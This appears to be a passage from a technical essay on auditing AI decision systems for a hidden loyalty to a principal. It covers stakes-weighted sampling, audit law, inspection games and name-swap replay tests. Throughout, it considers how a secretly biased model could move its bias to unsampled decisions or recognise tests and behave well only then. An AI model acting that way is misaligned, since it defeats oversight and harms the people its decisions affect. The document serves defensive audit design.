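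This kind of learning is hard in the worst case even for simple rules, such as combinations of attributes joined by "and", so an auditor should not expect a fast method that always finds an unfair group when there is one. In practice, ordinary machine-learning methods such as logistic regression often find good rules, and by the same equivalence, a method that succeeds on a particular dataset can also audit it. One study used simple regression to look for unfairly treated groups in a dataset on communities and crime with 18 protected attributes, and reported that it worked well enough both to audit classifiers and to train fairer ones. *Fairness of Explanations in Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2026) describes later experiments in which common methods for making models fairer often satisfied the constraints on each attribute but left substantial violations for combinations of attributes.

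Those results are encouraging for groups of a reasonable size, but for concentrated partiality the rule would barely beat chance. Predicting "the principal wins" for every large decision and "the principal loses" for every small one would be right 50.03% of the time. Many other rules would reach 50.03% by luck, and a learning method that looks for the most accurate rule over the whole record would be no more likely to choose this one than any of those.

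A system could also remove the tilt from the average entirely. If it deliberately let the principal lose 300 small decisions that an impartial system would have given him, his overall rate would be exactly 50%, and no sample of any size could reveal a tilt in the average. This would cost him $300,000 a year, compared with $3 billion from the large decisions. The small decisions would tilt against him by only 0.03 points. The large decisions would look just as biased as before to anyone who examined them separately.

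### The 2% exception in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144 prohibits employers from using automated tools in hiring and promotion unless an independent auditor has checked them for bias within the past year. *Notice of Adoption of Final Rule* (2023), issued by the city's Department of Consumer and Worker Protection, requires the auditor to calculate an impact ratio for each sex, each race or ethnicity, and each combination of these. The impact ratio is the rate at which the tool selects people in a category, divided by the rate for the category it selects most often. But the auditor "may exclude" a category from these calculations if it makes up less than 2% of the data.

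An auditor who uses the exception must justify it in the published summary and still report the number of applicants in the category and the rate at which the tool selected them, so a reader can work out the missing ratio. The department added the exception after public comments, and DCWP's *Automated Employment Decision Tools (Updated)* shows that Holistic AI, a company that conducts such audits, was among those who had raised the problem of small samples.

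An invented example in the rules shows why one might want the exception and what it can hide. The tool selects seven of the 17 Native American women in a pool of about 2,600 applicants. Their impact ratio is 0.789, the lowest of the 14 combinations and the only one below 0.8. (US agencies have generally treated a ratio below four-fifths as evidence of adverse impact, although Local Law 144 sets no passing mark.) These women make up 0.7% of the data, so an auditor could leave their ratio out. But if the tool had selected one more of them, the ratio would have been 0.90.

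In *Auditing the Audits*, Gerchick, Encarnación and colleagues (2025) collected all the audits under the law that they could find from July 2023 to early November 2024, 116 in total. They found that, under the exception, audits frequently left out the ratios for Native Hawaiian or Pacific Islander applicants and for American Indian or Alaska Native applicants. They also cite an earlier study of 13 audit reports, in which 20% of the 386 impact ratios had missing information, mainly for Indigenous groups.

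Unclassified cases also create the most uncertainty in small categories. Of the audits that Gerchick and colleagues collected, 83% lacked the race or sex of some applicants. To see how much this could matter, they calculated each category's selection rate as if all the unclassified applicants belonged to it and the tool had selected either all of them or none. The example in the rules has 250 unclassified applicants. The tool selected 215 of the 412 white men, but by this method their selection rate could be anywhere from 32% to 70%. The rate for the 17 Native American women could be anywhere from 3% to 96%. They acknowledge that the missing applicants are unlikely to all come from one category, but the same problem could easily arise when an auditor classifies decisions by their stakes. If 1% of the million decisions had no recorded value, she would have 10,000 unclassified decisions and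 only 1,000 that she knew to be large.

The law addresses discrimination between groups of people and was not designed to find a hidden principal. Enforcement has also been weak. DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC’s AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026) reports that the State Comptroller judged it "ineffective" in December 2025. Still, an auditor who applied the 2% exception to classes of decisions could leave out the large decisions in the running example, because their share is only one-twentieth of that threshold.

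Other parts of the rules exclude nothing but still let consequential decisions disappear into an average. When a tool scores applicants, the auditor compares how often each category scores above the median. Gerchick and colleagues object that employers may set a much higher cutoff. If an employer interviews only the ten highest scorers out of 1,000, a tool could reorder the top 50 to favour certain people without changing who is above the median, and the audit result would be the same. The rules also allow auditors to combine data from several employers and different kinds of jobs. In 62% of the audits, the researchers could not tell which jobs the tool had been used for, so a reader could not check senior appointments separately.

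## Sampling in proportion to stakes

The average tilt in the running example is only 0.03 points because every decision counts equally, whether it is worth $1,000 or $10 million. An auditor concerned about the money can instead weight each decision by its stakes. The 1,000 large decisions carry about 91% of the total value and have a tilt of 30 points, while the small ones have none, so the value-weighted tilt is about 27 points. This is also the share of the money that the bias moved, $3 billion out of $11 billion.

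The auditor has to sample large decisions at a higher rate than small ones, as well as weight the results by value. If she samples at random and only weights afterwards, she still needs about 22,000 decisions, because only one in a thousand is large.

### Dividing a sample between strata

An auditor who samples each stratum separately must decide how many decisions to take from each. The usual answer is Neyman's allocation, a rule that the statistician Jerzy Neyman published in 1934. In the version that allows for cost, the number she takes from a stratum should be proportional to

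N × σ / √c

Here N is the number of decisions in the stratum, σ is the standard deviation of what she is measuring, and c is the cost of reviewing one decision. So she samples more from strata that are large, variable or cheap to review.

The rule comes from asking where one more review would help most. If she takes n decisions from a stratum, her estimate of its total has a variance of N²σ²/n. One more review reduces that variance by about N²σ²/n² and costs c. If a dollar spent on reviews reduced the variance more in one stratum than in another, she could improve the estimate by moving money there. The best division therefore makes N²σ²/(n²c) equal across strata, and solving for n gives the rule.

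This doesn't help her if she measures wins and losses. A win is about as unpredictable as a coin toss in both strata, so σ is 0.5 in each. If all reviews cost the same, one in every thousand reviews goes to a large decision, just as in a simple random sample. This allocation gives the most precise estimate of the average tilt, but the average is the wrong thing to measure here.

She should measure money. If each win counts as the amount at stake, v, then the standard deviation becomes v × σ, and the rule becomes

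N × v × σ / √c

N × v is the total value of a stratum, which is $10 billion for the large decisions and $1 billion for the small ones. The large decisions now get 91% of the reviews. If a large decision takes 25 times as long to review as a small one, the auditor divides the large stratum's weight by √25, or 5, and its share of the reviews falls to 67%.

Financial auditors rarely have to add a weight for stakes because they already measure errors in money. The FRC's *ISA (UK) 530 (Updated May 2022)* (2022), the UK edition of the international standard on audit sampling, notes that auditors often stratify by monetary value. They do this to reduce variation within each stratum, which allows a smaller sample, and to direct more effort to the largest items, which may contain the largest overstatements.

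### Examining every item at the top

If the auditor can do 2,000 reviews, the rule assigns about 1,820 of them to large decisions, but there are only 1,000 large decisions. She should review all 1,000 and use the remaining reviews for small decisions.

Another reason financial auditors examine all the largest items is that a single error in one of them can make the accounts misleading. *AS 2315*, the sampling standard of the PCAOB, which oversees the auditors of US public companies, defines "tolerable misstatement" as the largest error an account can contain without making the financial statements materially wrong. Under this standard, auditors should examine every item for which they consider any sampling risk unjustified, such as an item in which one error could reach the tolerable misstatement. If an account totals $1 million and the tolerable misstatement is $50,000, at most 20 items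 can be that large.

The results from one stratum apply only to that stratum. In the FRC's example, 20% of the items in an account make up 90% of its value. The auditor can sample those items and reach a conclusion about that 90%, but she has to deal with the other 10% separately unless she considers it immaterial. In the running example, 0.1% of the decisions make up 91% of the value. If she read only the large decisions, about $1 billion would go unexamined. A system that sided with the principal in every small decision could gain him about half of that, which is small compared with $3 billion but may still matter to the people who lost it.

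### Giving every dollar the same chance

Stratified sampling requires the auditor to choose a cutoff for what counts as a large decision. Monetary-unit sampling avoids this by sampling individual dollars instead of invoices. Every dollar has the same chance of selection, and the auditor examines the invoice containing each selected dollar. A $10,000 invoice is therefore ten times as likely to be examined as a $1,000 one.

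In a PCAOB example, a $1 million account has a tolerable misstatement of $50,000. If exactly $50,000 is false, a randomly chosen dollar has a 5% chance of being false. The chance that n randomly chosen dollars are all genuine is 0.95ⁿ, which by the rule of three falls to about 5% when n is 3 / 0.05, or 60. So if the auditor selects 60 dollars at random and finds nothing wrong with the invoices that contain them, she can be about 95% confident that less than $50,000 is false. AS 2315 uses the same number in an example about checks on a company's procedures, where an auditor who finds no deviation in 60 items may conclude that the risk of a true rate above 5% is acceptably low.

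She then divides $1 million by 60, which gives an interval of $16,667. She lists the invoices in any order and keeps a running total. She chooses a random starting point within the first interval, say dollar 9,000, and from there selects every 16,667th dollar. The first few invoices might look like this:

| Invoice | Amount | Dollars it contains | Dollars selected |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | $4,000 | 1 to 4,000 | none |
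| B | $7,500 | 4,001 to 11,500 | 9,000 |
| C | $2,500 | 11,501 to 14,000 | none |
| D | $40,000 | 14,001 to 54,000 | 25,667 and 42,334 |
| E | $3,000 | 54,001 to 57,000 | none |

Invoice D is larger than the interval, so she would have selected it from any starting point. Monetary-unit sampling therefore selects all the largest items without a separate rule. In practice, auditors often take such items out before sampling. *Commission Delegated Regulation (EU) 2023/67* (2023), which sets out ready-made methods for auditing spending from several EU funds, has auditors examine every unit above the interval and then calculate a new interval for the rest.

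Finally, she projects the errors she finds onto the whole account. Suppose invoice B should have been for $6,000, so 20% of it is false. The selected dollar represents an interval of $16,667, so she projects an error of 20% of that, or $3,333. An error in invoice D needs no projection, because D represents only itself. She adds up the errors and compares the total with the tolerable $50,000. The PCAOB considers a projected total of $10,000 reassuring, whereas a total close to $50,000 may leave too high a risk that the true error is above the limit.

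(These methods are not about to change much. The IAASB's *Latest On Our Projects* (2026), from the board that writes the international standards, shows three related standards out for consultation until December 15, 2026. ISA 530 is not among them.)

An auditor of AI decisions can sample the same way, using stakes in place of invoice amounts. The value-weighted tilt in the running example is about 27 points, so the sample-size formula gives 1.96 / 0.27², or about 27 picks. The sampling interval is about $407 million. Each large decision has a 2.5% chance of selection, and each small one has a 1 in 407,000 chance. On average, about 24 or 25 of the 27 picks are large decisions.

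The auditor flags the system if the principal wins at least 19 of the 27 decisions, or at most 8. This rule has an exact false-alarm rate of 5.2% and a power of 86%. She needs 27 decisions instead of the 22 that are enough when she samples only large ones, because about one in 11 of her picks is a small decision with no bias. However, she doesn't have to know the stakes at which the bias begins.

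### Why a decision is harder to check than an invoice

An auditor can usually tell whether an invoice amount is wrong by comparing it with the order, the delivery note and the payment. But she cannot detect bias in a defensible decision by reading it, however carefully.

This changes the number of picks less than one might expect. The bias changed the outcome of 300 large decisions, which account for about 27% of the money at stake. If the auditor could recognise those decisions, ten value-weighted picks would give her a 96% chance of finding at least one. Because she can't, she has to count wins, which takes 27 picks.

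It matters more to what she can conclude when she finds nothing. If she samples 60 invoices and all are correct, she can be reasonably confident that less than 5% of the account is false. If she instead makes 60 value-weighted picks among the AI system's decisions and the principal wins exactly 30, the value-weighted tilt could still be as high as 13 points at the usual 95% confidence. A tilt of that size would move about $1.4 billion a year.

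Auditing standards use the term "non-sampling risk" for the chance that an auditor looks at an item and misses the problem. The FRC gives the failure to recognise a misstatement as an example. The PCAOB says in its current standard that an auditor could miss a material misstatement even after examining every transaction, but that good planning and supervision can make the risk negligible. (An amended version of that paragraph takes effect on December 15, 2026.) Better supervision would not help an auditor detect bias in a defensible decision, because the evidence of bias is not in the file.

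An auditor of an AI system also learns less from full examination than a financial auditor does, for the same reason. If the $10 billion were at stake in a single decision instead of 1,000, a financial auditor could examine that one item and know whether 91% of the total was right, while the auditor of the AI system would have only one more defensible decision. Monetary-unit sampling wouldn't help her either, because about 25 of her 27 picks would land on that decision, and she would learn no more from them than from one. The calculation of 27 picks works only because the value is spread over many large decisions.

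Financial auditors also tend to check less when a system seems to work well, which is risky if the system might be disloyal. Under the European Commission's rules, auditors who sample spending need a confidence level of at least 90% if they rate the system of controls as unreliable, but 60% can be enough if they rate it as reliable. Auditors may also cap the sample at 50 units if a programme's controls rate well enough. If 2% of the money is false, which is the most these rules tolerate, a random sample of 50 euros has about a 64% chance of including a false one.

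That is a reasonable way to save effort when errors are unintentional, because past accuracy then predicts future accuracy. But a system with a secret loyalty may have a good record because it has been impartial in every decision that did not matter. The cap alone would do little harm in the running example, where 50 value-weighted picks can detect a tilt of about 20 points. A lower confidence level is harder to justify, because a clean record on small decisions does not make bias in large ones less likely.

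### When the recorded stakes are wrong

The auditor has to know the stakes before she draws the sample. Moderate errors in the recorded stakes hardly matter. If the record showed every large decision at half or double its true value, with equal probability, about 93% of value-weighted picks would still be large decisions. Errors matter more when the record lists large decisions as small or small ones as large.

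Suppose a company has no record of the sums involved, so the auditor uses a rule of thumb to flag decisions that look consequential. If only 10% of the flagged decisions really are consequential, the tilt across all of them is diluted tenfold, to 3 points, and the auditor needs to sample about 2,180 flagged decisions instead of 22 consequential ones.

She can avoid most of the extra work if she can tell a decision's true stakes once she opens the file. She then sets aside the nine in ten that turn out to be minor and tests only the rest, so about 220 files give her the 22 decisions she needs. But she should decide which files to set aside before she looks at who won, because otherwise she may be more willing to call a decision consequential when the principal won it.

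High-stakes decisions that the rule fails to flag can be a worse problem. Random misses do little harm because the flagged decisions are still typical. But if the bias occurs only in unflagged decisions, no sample of flagged ones can find it, however large. This could happen if the rule measures stakes in money and the bias occurs in decisions that matter for other reasons.

The PCAOB describes a similar problem with accounts. An auditor cannot find sales missing from a company's books by sampling the sales recorded there, so she has to start from another source where the missing sales would appear, such as shipping documents. Likewise, an auditor of AI decisions should not rely on the system's own estimate of the stakes. If the system recorded a $10 million claim as a $1,000 one, the auditor would be 10,000 times less likely to select it. Later payments, or the sums the parties claimed,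 would be safer sources.

She can also set aside part of her sample for unflagged decisions, mainly to test the labels. If one unflagged decision in a thousand is consequential, a random sample of 3,000 will probably include at least one, by the rule of three, and she will learn that the labels miss important cases. Testing such cases for a 30-point tilt would take about 22,000 unflagged decisions, so it would make more sense to improve the labels first.

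An auditor can use the sample to improve her labels. The FRC notes that errors in a sample may share a feature, such as a location or a product line, and that the auditor may then decide to examine every item with that feature. Such errors, it adds, may be intentional and indicate fraud. If the principal's wins are concentrated in one region, the auditor of an AI system can similarly examine more decisions from that region. She has to test her suspicion on new decisions, though, because any large sample will contain some cluster of wins by luck.

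### Where a partial system would move its bias

So far we have assumed that the system does not respond to the audit. But whoever trained it may know how the auditor works, and could train it to be biased in the kinds of cases she samples least.

A fixed threshold makes this easy. Suppose the stakes of the 1,000 large decisions were spread evenly from $5 million to $15 million, and the auditor examined every decision worth at least $10 million and none below that. The attacker could confine the bias to the 500 decisions below the threshold. With the same 30-point tilt, the principal would still gain about $1.1 billion a year. Since nobody would examine those decisions, the attacker would have little reason to stop at 30 points. If the system always sided with the principal in them, he would gain about $1.9 billion a year.

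Monetary-unit sampling has no such gap. A decision worth half the sampling interval has a 50% chance of being selected, and one worth slightly less than the full interval is almost certain to be selected.

A simple inspection game shows why sampling in proportion to stakes is a good policy. An inspector with a limited budget chooses what to check, and an opponent chooses where to cheat, knowing her policy but not which items she will draw.

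Suppose the auditor reviews a decision with probability a, and the principal would gain v by winning it. If the system has a tilt of d in that decision, as a fraction, it adds v × d to the principal's expected gains. It also adds a × d to the number of extra wins that the auditor can expect to see in her sample. The principal's gain for each extra win that she sees is therefore

v / a

An attacker who wants to gain as much as possible without creating a visible pattern will put the bias where v / a is highest, so the auditor wants to make the maximum of v / a as low as possible.

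Let B be the number of decisions she can afford to review, which is also the sum of all her audit probabilities, and let V be the sum of all the possible gains. She cannot push v / a below V / B everywhere. If she could, every v would be less than a × V / B, and since the a's add up to B, the v's would add up to less than V, which contradicts the definition of V. The best she can do is to make the ratio equal to V / B for every decision. This requires

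a = B × v / V

so the probability of an audit should be proportional to what partiality would gain. If the gain is the amount at stake, this is monetary-unit sampling.

Suppose she can review 1,100 decisions a year. If she chooses them at random, v / a for a large decision is about $9 billion. The system could carry out its whole $3 billion bias, and her sample would contain, on average, only a third of one extra win. If she samples in proportion to stakes, she reviews all 1,000 large decisions and about 100 of the 999,000 small ones, and v / a is about $10 million for every decision. Her sample would then contain about 300 extra wins from the same bias.

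The attacker can no longer gain anything by moving the bias. With proportional sampling, the expected number of extra wins in the sample depends only on how much money the bias moves. It makes no difference whether the system moves $3 billion through 300 large decisions or a little at a time through many medium-sized ones. (It couldn't move that much through the small decisions in this example, which are worth only $1 billion altogether.)

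The attacker can still choose a smaller bias. With 27 value-weighted picks, the auditor has an 80% chance of detecting a bias that moves about $3 billion a year, and 1,100 picks lower that amount to about $460 million. Reviewing more than 1,100 would hardly lower it further, because she would already be reading all 1,000 large decisions and could add only small ones.

A review probability also cannot exceed 1, so if one decision is worth more than V / B, the auditor cannot review it often enough to offset its size. Bias there remains more profitable than anywhere else, even though she examines the decision every time. Stakes are also only a proxy for what the principal would gain. He may have no interest in most of the large decisions, and if the auditor has some idea who he is, she would do better to concentrate on those where he does.

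### What election auditors do

Election officials face a similar problem. To check an electronic count, they can hand-count the paper ballots in randomly chosen precincts and compare the results. An attacker can change more votes in a large precinct than in a small one. Aslam, Popa and Rivest (2008), in *On Auditing Elections When Precincts Have Different Sizes*, warned that when precinct sizes differ, methods designed for equal-sized precincts can be inefficient or give less statistical confidence than they appear to.

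Suppose an attacker has to change 2,000 votes to reverse an election result. He could change them all in one large precinct or change 200 in each of ten small ones. If officials check each precinct with a probability of 10%, they have a 65% chance of catching him in the small precincts but only a 10% chance in the large one, so he will choose the large one.

Rivest (2008), in a working paper of the same title, considered audits in which officials decide independently for each precinct whether to check it, with a probability that depends on its size. One of the methods that Aslam and colleagues evaluated, called NegExp for "negative exponential", sets this probability at

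1 − e^(−b / w)

where b is the largest number of votes by which the precinct's count could plausibly be wrong, and w is a constant that the officials choose to fit their budget. The probability that a precinct escapes the audit is e^(−b / w). To find the probability that several corrupted precincts all escape, one multiplies these terms together, which adds up the b's in the exponent. The attacker's chance of escaping therefore depends only on the total number of votes he could have changed, not on how he divided them among precincts.

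If the officials choose w so that they check a precinct with 200 changeable votes 10% of the time, they will check one with 2,000 changeable votes 65% of the time. The attacker now faces the same 65% risk whether he changes 2,000 votes in one large precinct or 200 in each of ten small ones. For small precincts, the probability of a check is almost exactly proportional to b, as in the inspection game. For large ones it levels off, because it cannot exceed 1.

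Another of their methods, PPEBWR ("probability proportional to error bound, with replacement"), is even closer to monetary-unit sampling, with votes in place of dollars. Officials make a series of draws, and in each one a precinct's chance of selection is proportional to b.

Election auditors need to check only one corrupted precinct to discover that something is wrong, because a hand count that disagrees with the electronic count is evidence by itself. When an AI system's decisions are each defensible on their own, the probability of reviewing a biased decision is much higher than the probability of detecting the bias. An auditor of such a system can distribute her reviews the same way election auditors do, but she needs enough of them to establish a pattern.

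### Whether to announce what the audit will cover

An auditor can sometimes be right to announce in advance which decisions she will review, even though an attacker then knows where not to put the bias. Lazear (2006), in *Speeding, Terrorism, and Teaching to the Test*, shows this by asking whether schools should announce what an exam will cover. An earlier version, *Speeding, Tax Fraud, and Teaching to the Test*, compares this to telling drivers where the police are. Announcing the content is better for students who find learning difficult, or when monitoring is inefficient, because incentives spread too thinly have no effect on these students. Schools should leave the content open for students who learn easily.

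The same reasoning applies to the 1,000 large decisions if the attacker weighs the gain from each biased act against the risk of exposure. Suppose a biased act in a reviewed decision has a 1% chance of exposing a loyalty worth $3 billion to the principal. The expected loss from a biased act is then $30 million if the decision is reviewed, compared with a gain of $10 million.

If the auditor can review only 100 of the large decisions and keeps her choice secret, each biased act has a 10% chance of review and an expected cost of $3 million. The attacker would accept that cost, so the system would be biased in all 1,000. Announcing which 100 she will review would be a small improvement, because the system would be impartial in those and biased only in the other 900. But if she can review 500, the expected cost under secrecy rises to $15 million, and bias no longer pays in any of the 1,000 decisions.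 Announcing her choice would then be a mistake, because the system could safely be biased in the other 500.

The argument is about preventing bias, and an auditor usually also wants to discover it. If she announces the 100 decisions and the system is impartial in all of them, her results will look perfectly clean while the bias continues elsewhere. She may even conclude that the system is trustworthy and reduce the audit. An announcement therefore makes most sense when protecting a few particular decisions matters more than finding out whether the system is loyal to somebody, and even then only if the attacker can still adjust the system. A model that someone has already trained to favour the principal in large decisions won't necessarily change its behaviour because the auditor has published a list. (A model that can recognise an audit might behave well in the reviewed cases without any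 announcement.)

The auditor can, however, safely publish her rule of sampling in proportion to stakes. The attacker in the inspection game already knew this rule and still could not gain by moving the bias to other decisions. She only has to keep the random draws secret until the system has made its decisions.

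## Rerunning one decision with the names exchanged

An auditor can give a model the same decision a thousand times and get a fresh answer each time, because the model keeps no memory of a case unless the software around it stores a record. A human official asked to decide again would remember his first answer and probably wonder why she was asking. Replay removes the shortage of cases, at least for an auditor who has the files and access to the model, so she no longer has to wait two years to collect 20 large decisions.

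Replaying a decision unchanged shows how consistent the model is, but not whether it is fair. If it chooses the principal's bid in 48 of 50 runs, that bid may simply be better. To separate the effect of the bidder's name from the merits of the bid, the auditor exchanges the names. Suppose bid A is cheaper and bid B promises earlier delivery. One version of the file attributes bid A to the principal and bid B to a rival, and the other swaps the names but changes nothing else. An impartial model should choose the same bid in both versions, whether A or B, while a model biased toward the principal will tend to choose whichever bid has his name on it.

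The auditor also no longer needs to know the fair rate. In the matched test, the principal and his rival make the same bids, so the strength of the bids cancels out.

Researchers have long used this design on people. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* (2026) traces the design's influence to a 2004 field experiment by Bertrand and Mullainathan, in which fictitious résumés with different racially suggestive names received substantially different numbers of callbacks. An employer who got the same résumé under two names would notice, so such studies have to compare averages across employers. With a model, auditors can submit each version separately and compare the two decisions directly.

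### Setting up the matched test

One rival is not enough. If the model keeps choosing the principal over a particular firm, it may favour the principal or it may have something against the firm. The auditor therefore repeats the exchange with several control names, and also runs the control names against each other. A loyal model should prefer the principal to all of them by more than it prefers any of them to the rest. (Lamerton and Roger also tried swapping the principal in their laboratory tests.)

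The order of the options matters too. Mozo Quesada, Gálvez Rojas and López Valverde (2026), in *Swap, Replicate, Read the Mass*, studied models that return a choice with a probability attached instead of writing text. Swapping the first two options changed from 0% to 72.6% of the choices, depending on the model. If an auditor always lists the principal's bid first, a model that tends to pick whichever option comes first will look loyal to him. She should run both assignments of names in both orders, which makes four versions of each scenario.

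She also has to make the model choose one person over the other. *Position* (2026), a paper on measuring fairness in generative models, describes a test in which a small Mistral model had to assign roles to two people, Philippe and Elena. When no cue favoured either person and the output had little randomness, 82% of the 50 results were ambiguous.

Finally, she needs to know how often the model changes its answer for no good reason. Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026), in *Compared to What?*, changed the patient's gender in 919 medical questions, and DeepSeek-R1 changed its answer to 14.9% of them. It also changed 14.1% of its answers when they only reworded one sentence in each question, so the first figure alone isn't enough to show gender bias. Basu and Chakraborty (2026), in *When Names Change Verdicts*, found a similar pattern in 11 models making decisions in areas such as hiring, loans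 and sentencing. Exchanging names and other demographic details changed 2.2% of decisions on average, while changing only the punctuation or a single synonym changed about 5%.

*EQUITRIAGE* (2026), an audit of how models prioritise emergency patients, used two simple controls that would also work here. One replaced the patient's name with another from the same gender and racial group, such as Keisha with Aaliyah. The other gave the model the same 500 cases twice.

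### Counting only the pairs that change

Suppose the auditor has 25 scenarios and runs each one once in each version. If the model sides with the principal 80% of the time, as in the large decisions of the running example, she can expect results like these:

| Bid A under the principal's name | Bid A under the rival's name | Pairs | Who won |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wins | Wins | 4 | Bid A both times |
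| Loses | Loses | 4 | Bid B both times |
| Wins | Loses | 16 | The principal both times |
| Loses | Wins | 1 | The rival both times |

In eight pairs the same bid won under either name, so they give no evidence of favouritism in either direction. In the other 17, the winning bid changed when the names were exchanged. An impartial model would also change its answer sometimes, but each change would be as likely to help the rival as the principal, like a coin toss. The chance that at least 16 of the 17 would favour the principal by luck is 18 in 131,072, or about 1 in 7,300. This is McNemar's test.

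She can also estimate the tilt. The principal won both times in 16 pairs and lost both times in one, a net gain of 15 pairs out of 25, or 60 percentage points. The tilt is half of that, 30 points, because the exchange compares a bid helped by the tilt with the same bid hurt by it.

The auditor wastes time if she replays a decision in which one bid is good enough to win under any name. She should pick close cases, where a biased system could also favour the principal and still make a defensible decision. As with large decisions, she needs at least five changed pairs to flag anything.

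The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose 14 pairs out of 100 change when the auditor exchanges the names, and 14 also change when she rewords a sentence. If she compares only the rates, she will find nothing. But if all 14 changes from exchanging the names favored the principal, the odds of that happening by luck would be 1 in 16,384. Yang and colleagues therefore recommend testing for direction separately when there is reason to expect one. Their method found clear gender bias in models that guessed people's occupations from biographies. They also used it to re-examine an earlier study, which had reported that medical models were sensitive to patients' gender and to writing style, and only 5 of 120 tests were significant.

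If the model reports probabilities, the auditor should use them. A fall from 95% to 85% in the probability of choosing a bid is a real effect of the name, but it will rarely change the choice. Mozo Quesada and colleagues found an extreme case in a commercial model called Jev. When questions gave too little information to answer, Jev declined to choose 99.5% of the time, but the probabilities behind those answers still favoured the stereotype.

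### Why fifty runs are not fifty decisions

Replay makes it easy to run a few scenarios many times. An auditor who runs 20 scenarios 50 times each has 1,000 results, but they provide far less evidence than 1,000 independent decisions would.

Any peculiarity of a scenario affects all 50 of its runs. For example, if the principal's name sounds like a shipping company's and one of the contracts is for shipping, the model may prefer him for a reason unrelated to loyalty. In another scenario, the name might count against him. With enough scenarios these effects roughly cancel out, but more runs of the same scenario only repeat them.

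The size of the problem depends on r, the correlation between runs of the same scenario. It is 0 if two runs of one scenario are no more alike than runs of two different scenarios, and 1 if every run of a scenario gives the same result. If each result has a variance of σ², the sum of m independent results has a variance of mσ². When the results are correlated, each of the m(m − 1) ordered pairs of runs adds another rσ². The total is

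mσ² × [1 + (m − 1)r]

so the variance is larger by the factor in brackets. The auditor should divide her total number of runs by the same factor. For 20 scenarios with 50 runs each and r = 0.5, the factor is 25.5, and the 1,000 runs are worth about 39 independent decisions.

| Scenarios | Runs of each | Total runs | Worth in independent decisions, if r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 1 | 20 | 20 |
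| 20 | 5 | 100 | 33 |
| 20 | 50 | 1,000 | 39 |
| 20 | No limit | No limit | 40 |
| 200 | 5 | 1,000 | 333 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 1,000 | 1,000 |

After the first few runs of each scenario, adding scenarios helps the auditor more than adding runs. Replaying k scenarios any number of times gives no more information than k / r independent decisions. If r is 0.5, an organisation with ten large decisions a year can get the equivalent of almost 20 independent decisions, just short of the 22 it needs to detect a 30-point tilt. To reach 22, it would have to add scenarios, for example by varying the facts of the ten it has.

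A matched test measures the difference between the two versions, so r describes how much the effect of the names varies from one scenario to another. It is probably lower than the correlation between the raw decisions, because taking the difference cancels out the strength of the bids. The auditor can avoid estimating r by averaging all the runs of a scenario into one number and treating each scenario as a single observation.

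In part of their study of AI coding agents, *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits*, Lim and Neo (2026) scored how realistic 90 test conversations looked. They had built all 90 from the same ten real coding sessions, and differences between the sessions accounted for 92% of the variation in the scores. If r, the correlation between scores from the same session, was about 0.92, the 90 conversations gave about as much information as 11 independent ones. Lim and Neo based their margin of error on the ten sessions.

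### What a name brings with it

One objection to the matched test is that real parties differ in ways that matter. A model may have learned in training that the principal's firm finishes its projects on time and that a rival has a history of lawsuits. An impartial judge might take that into account, so a preference for the principal's name is not always favouritism. *Status Association Does Not Reliably Predict Decision Leakage* makes the related point that a name rarely stands for a single attribute. Reputation can also have a large effect. When Basu and Chakraborty changed the credentials behind a piece of financial analysis, for instance from a leading bank's top analyst to a small investor's blog, the models changed 22.6% of their investment recommendations.

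The auditor can reduce this problem by choosing control names of similar standing and by running the same exchange in small decisions. If the model favors the principal by 30 points when $10 million is at stake and not at all when $1,000 is at stake, reputation is unlikely to explain the difference, although a contractor's reliability may matter more on a large project. The auditor can also put the relevant facts about both firms in the file. If the preference remains, reputation becomes a less plausible explanation.

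She could instead invent both parties, so that neither has a reputation. But a model loyal to a real company may treat two invented ones alike, so finding no bias would be little evidence against that loyalty. She would do better to keep the real name of a suspected principal and invent only his rivals, or use real rivals of similar standing. For that she needs a list of suspects, which she can draw up by asking who would gain from the decisions.

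Exchanging names can also make the facts inconsistent. If the file says the principal's firm has had its headquarters in Rotterdam since 1920, putting the rival's name in that sentence makes it false, and the model may notice. The auditor can change the related facts too, but then she is no longer testing the name alone, and she needs the rewording controls even more. If no sensible exchange exists, she should leave the case out and say so, as *EQUITRIAGE* did with the 22 vignettes it excluded from its paired comparisons.

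### When the model recognises the test

Sampling has one advantage over replay because it examines decisions the system made in real use. In a replay, the model may detect that it is being tested and behave better than usual.

Suppose it recognises a share s of the tests and answers those impartially. If the tilt in real use is d, the auditor will measure a tilt of only (1 − s)d. This is the same dilution as when she draws a class of decisions too widely, and it has the same cost. The required sample grows by a factor of

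1 / (1 − s)²

Detecting the 30-point tilt normally takes 22 decisions. She needs about 87 if the model recognises half the tests and about 545 if it recognises 80% of them. If it recognises every test, the measured tilt is zero, so no sample is large enough to detect the real one.

A clean result also becomes harder to interpret. If the auditor is confident that the measured tilt is at most 5 points, but the model may have recognised 80% of the tests, the real tilt could be as high as 25 points.

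The value of s is hard to estimate because it combines how often a model recognises a test with whether it then acts differently. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, treats these as separate questions. Most measurements cover only recognition, so they suggest only how large s could be.

By that measure s could be large. In *EvalDetectBench*, Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026) showed 12 models 746 transcripts, 413 from tests and 333 from real use. They calculated how often each model rated a random test transcript as more test-like than a random real one, where guessing would give 50%. The results ranged from 76% for Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Haiku 4.5 to 89% for Claude Opus 4.6. The newest models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each scored higher than the same company's older ones, so later models may well do better. They built on a 2025 benchmark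 by Needham and colleagues, on which the best score was 83% overall and 95% for tasks in which the model acts on its own using software tools.

These models were asked directly whether they had seen a test. Without being asked, they may not think about it, or they may think about it and not mention it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that the internal activity of six models differed between test prompts and real ones. It also mentions an outside evaluator that declined to assess a frontier model's alignment because the model talked about being tested so often that the results would have been unreliable.

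### Whether high stakes give the test away

Dramatic scenarios seem to make models more suspicious. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) gave four models simulated work as research assistants in an AI company. When the tasks imitated ordinary coding work, the models could hardly tell the simulation from real use, and the best was right 62% of the time. They were much better at recognising a simulation when it gave them an opportunity to sabotage safety research, and they often explained that the situation was unusually sensitive and the stakes were high.

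Some models also raised the possibility of a test without being asked. Across all the scenarios, a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 did so in 12.7% of cases, or 17.1% when it could reason first, compared with 26.5% and 36.3% for Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the sabotage scenarios differed from ordinary work in more than their stakes, so it isn't clear how much the stakes contributed.

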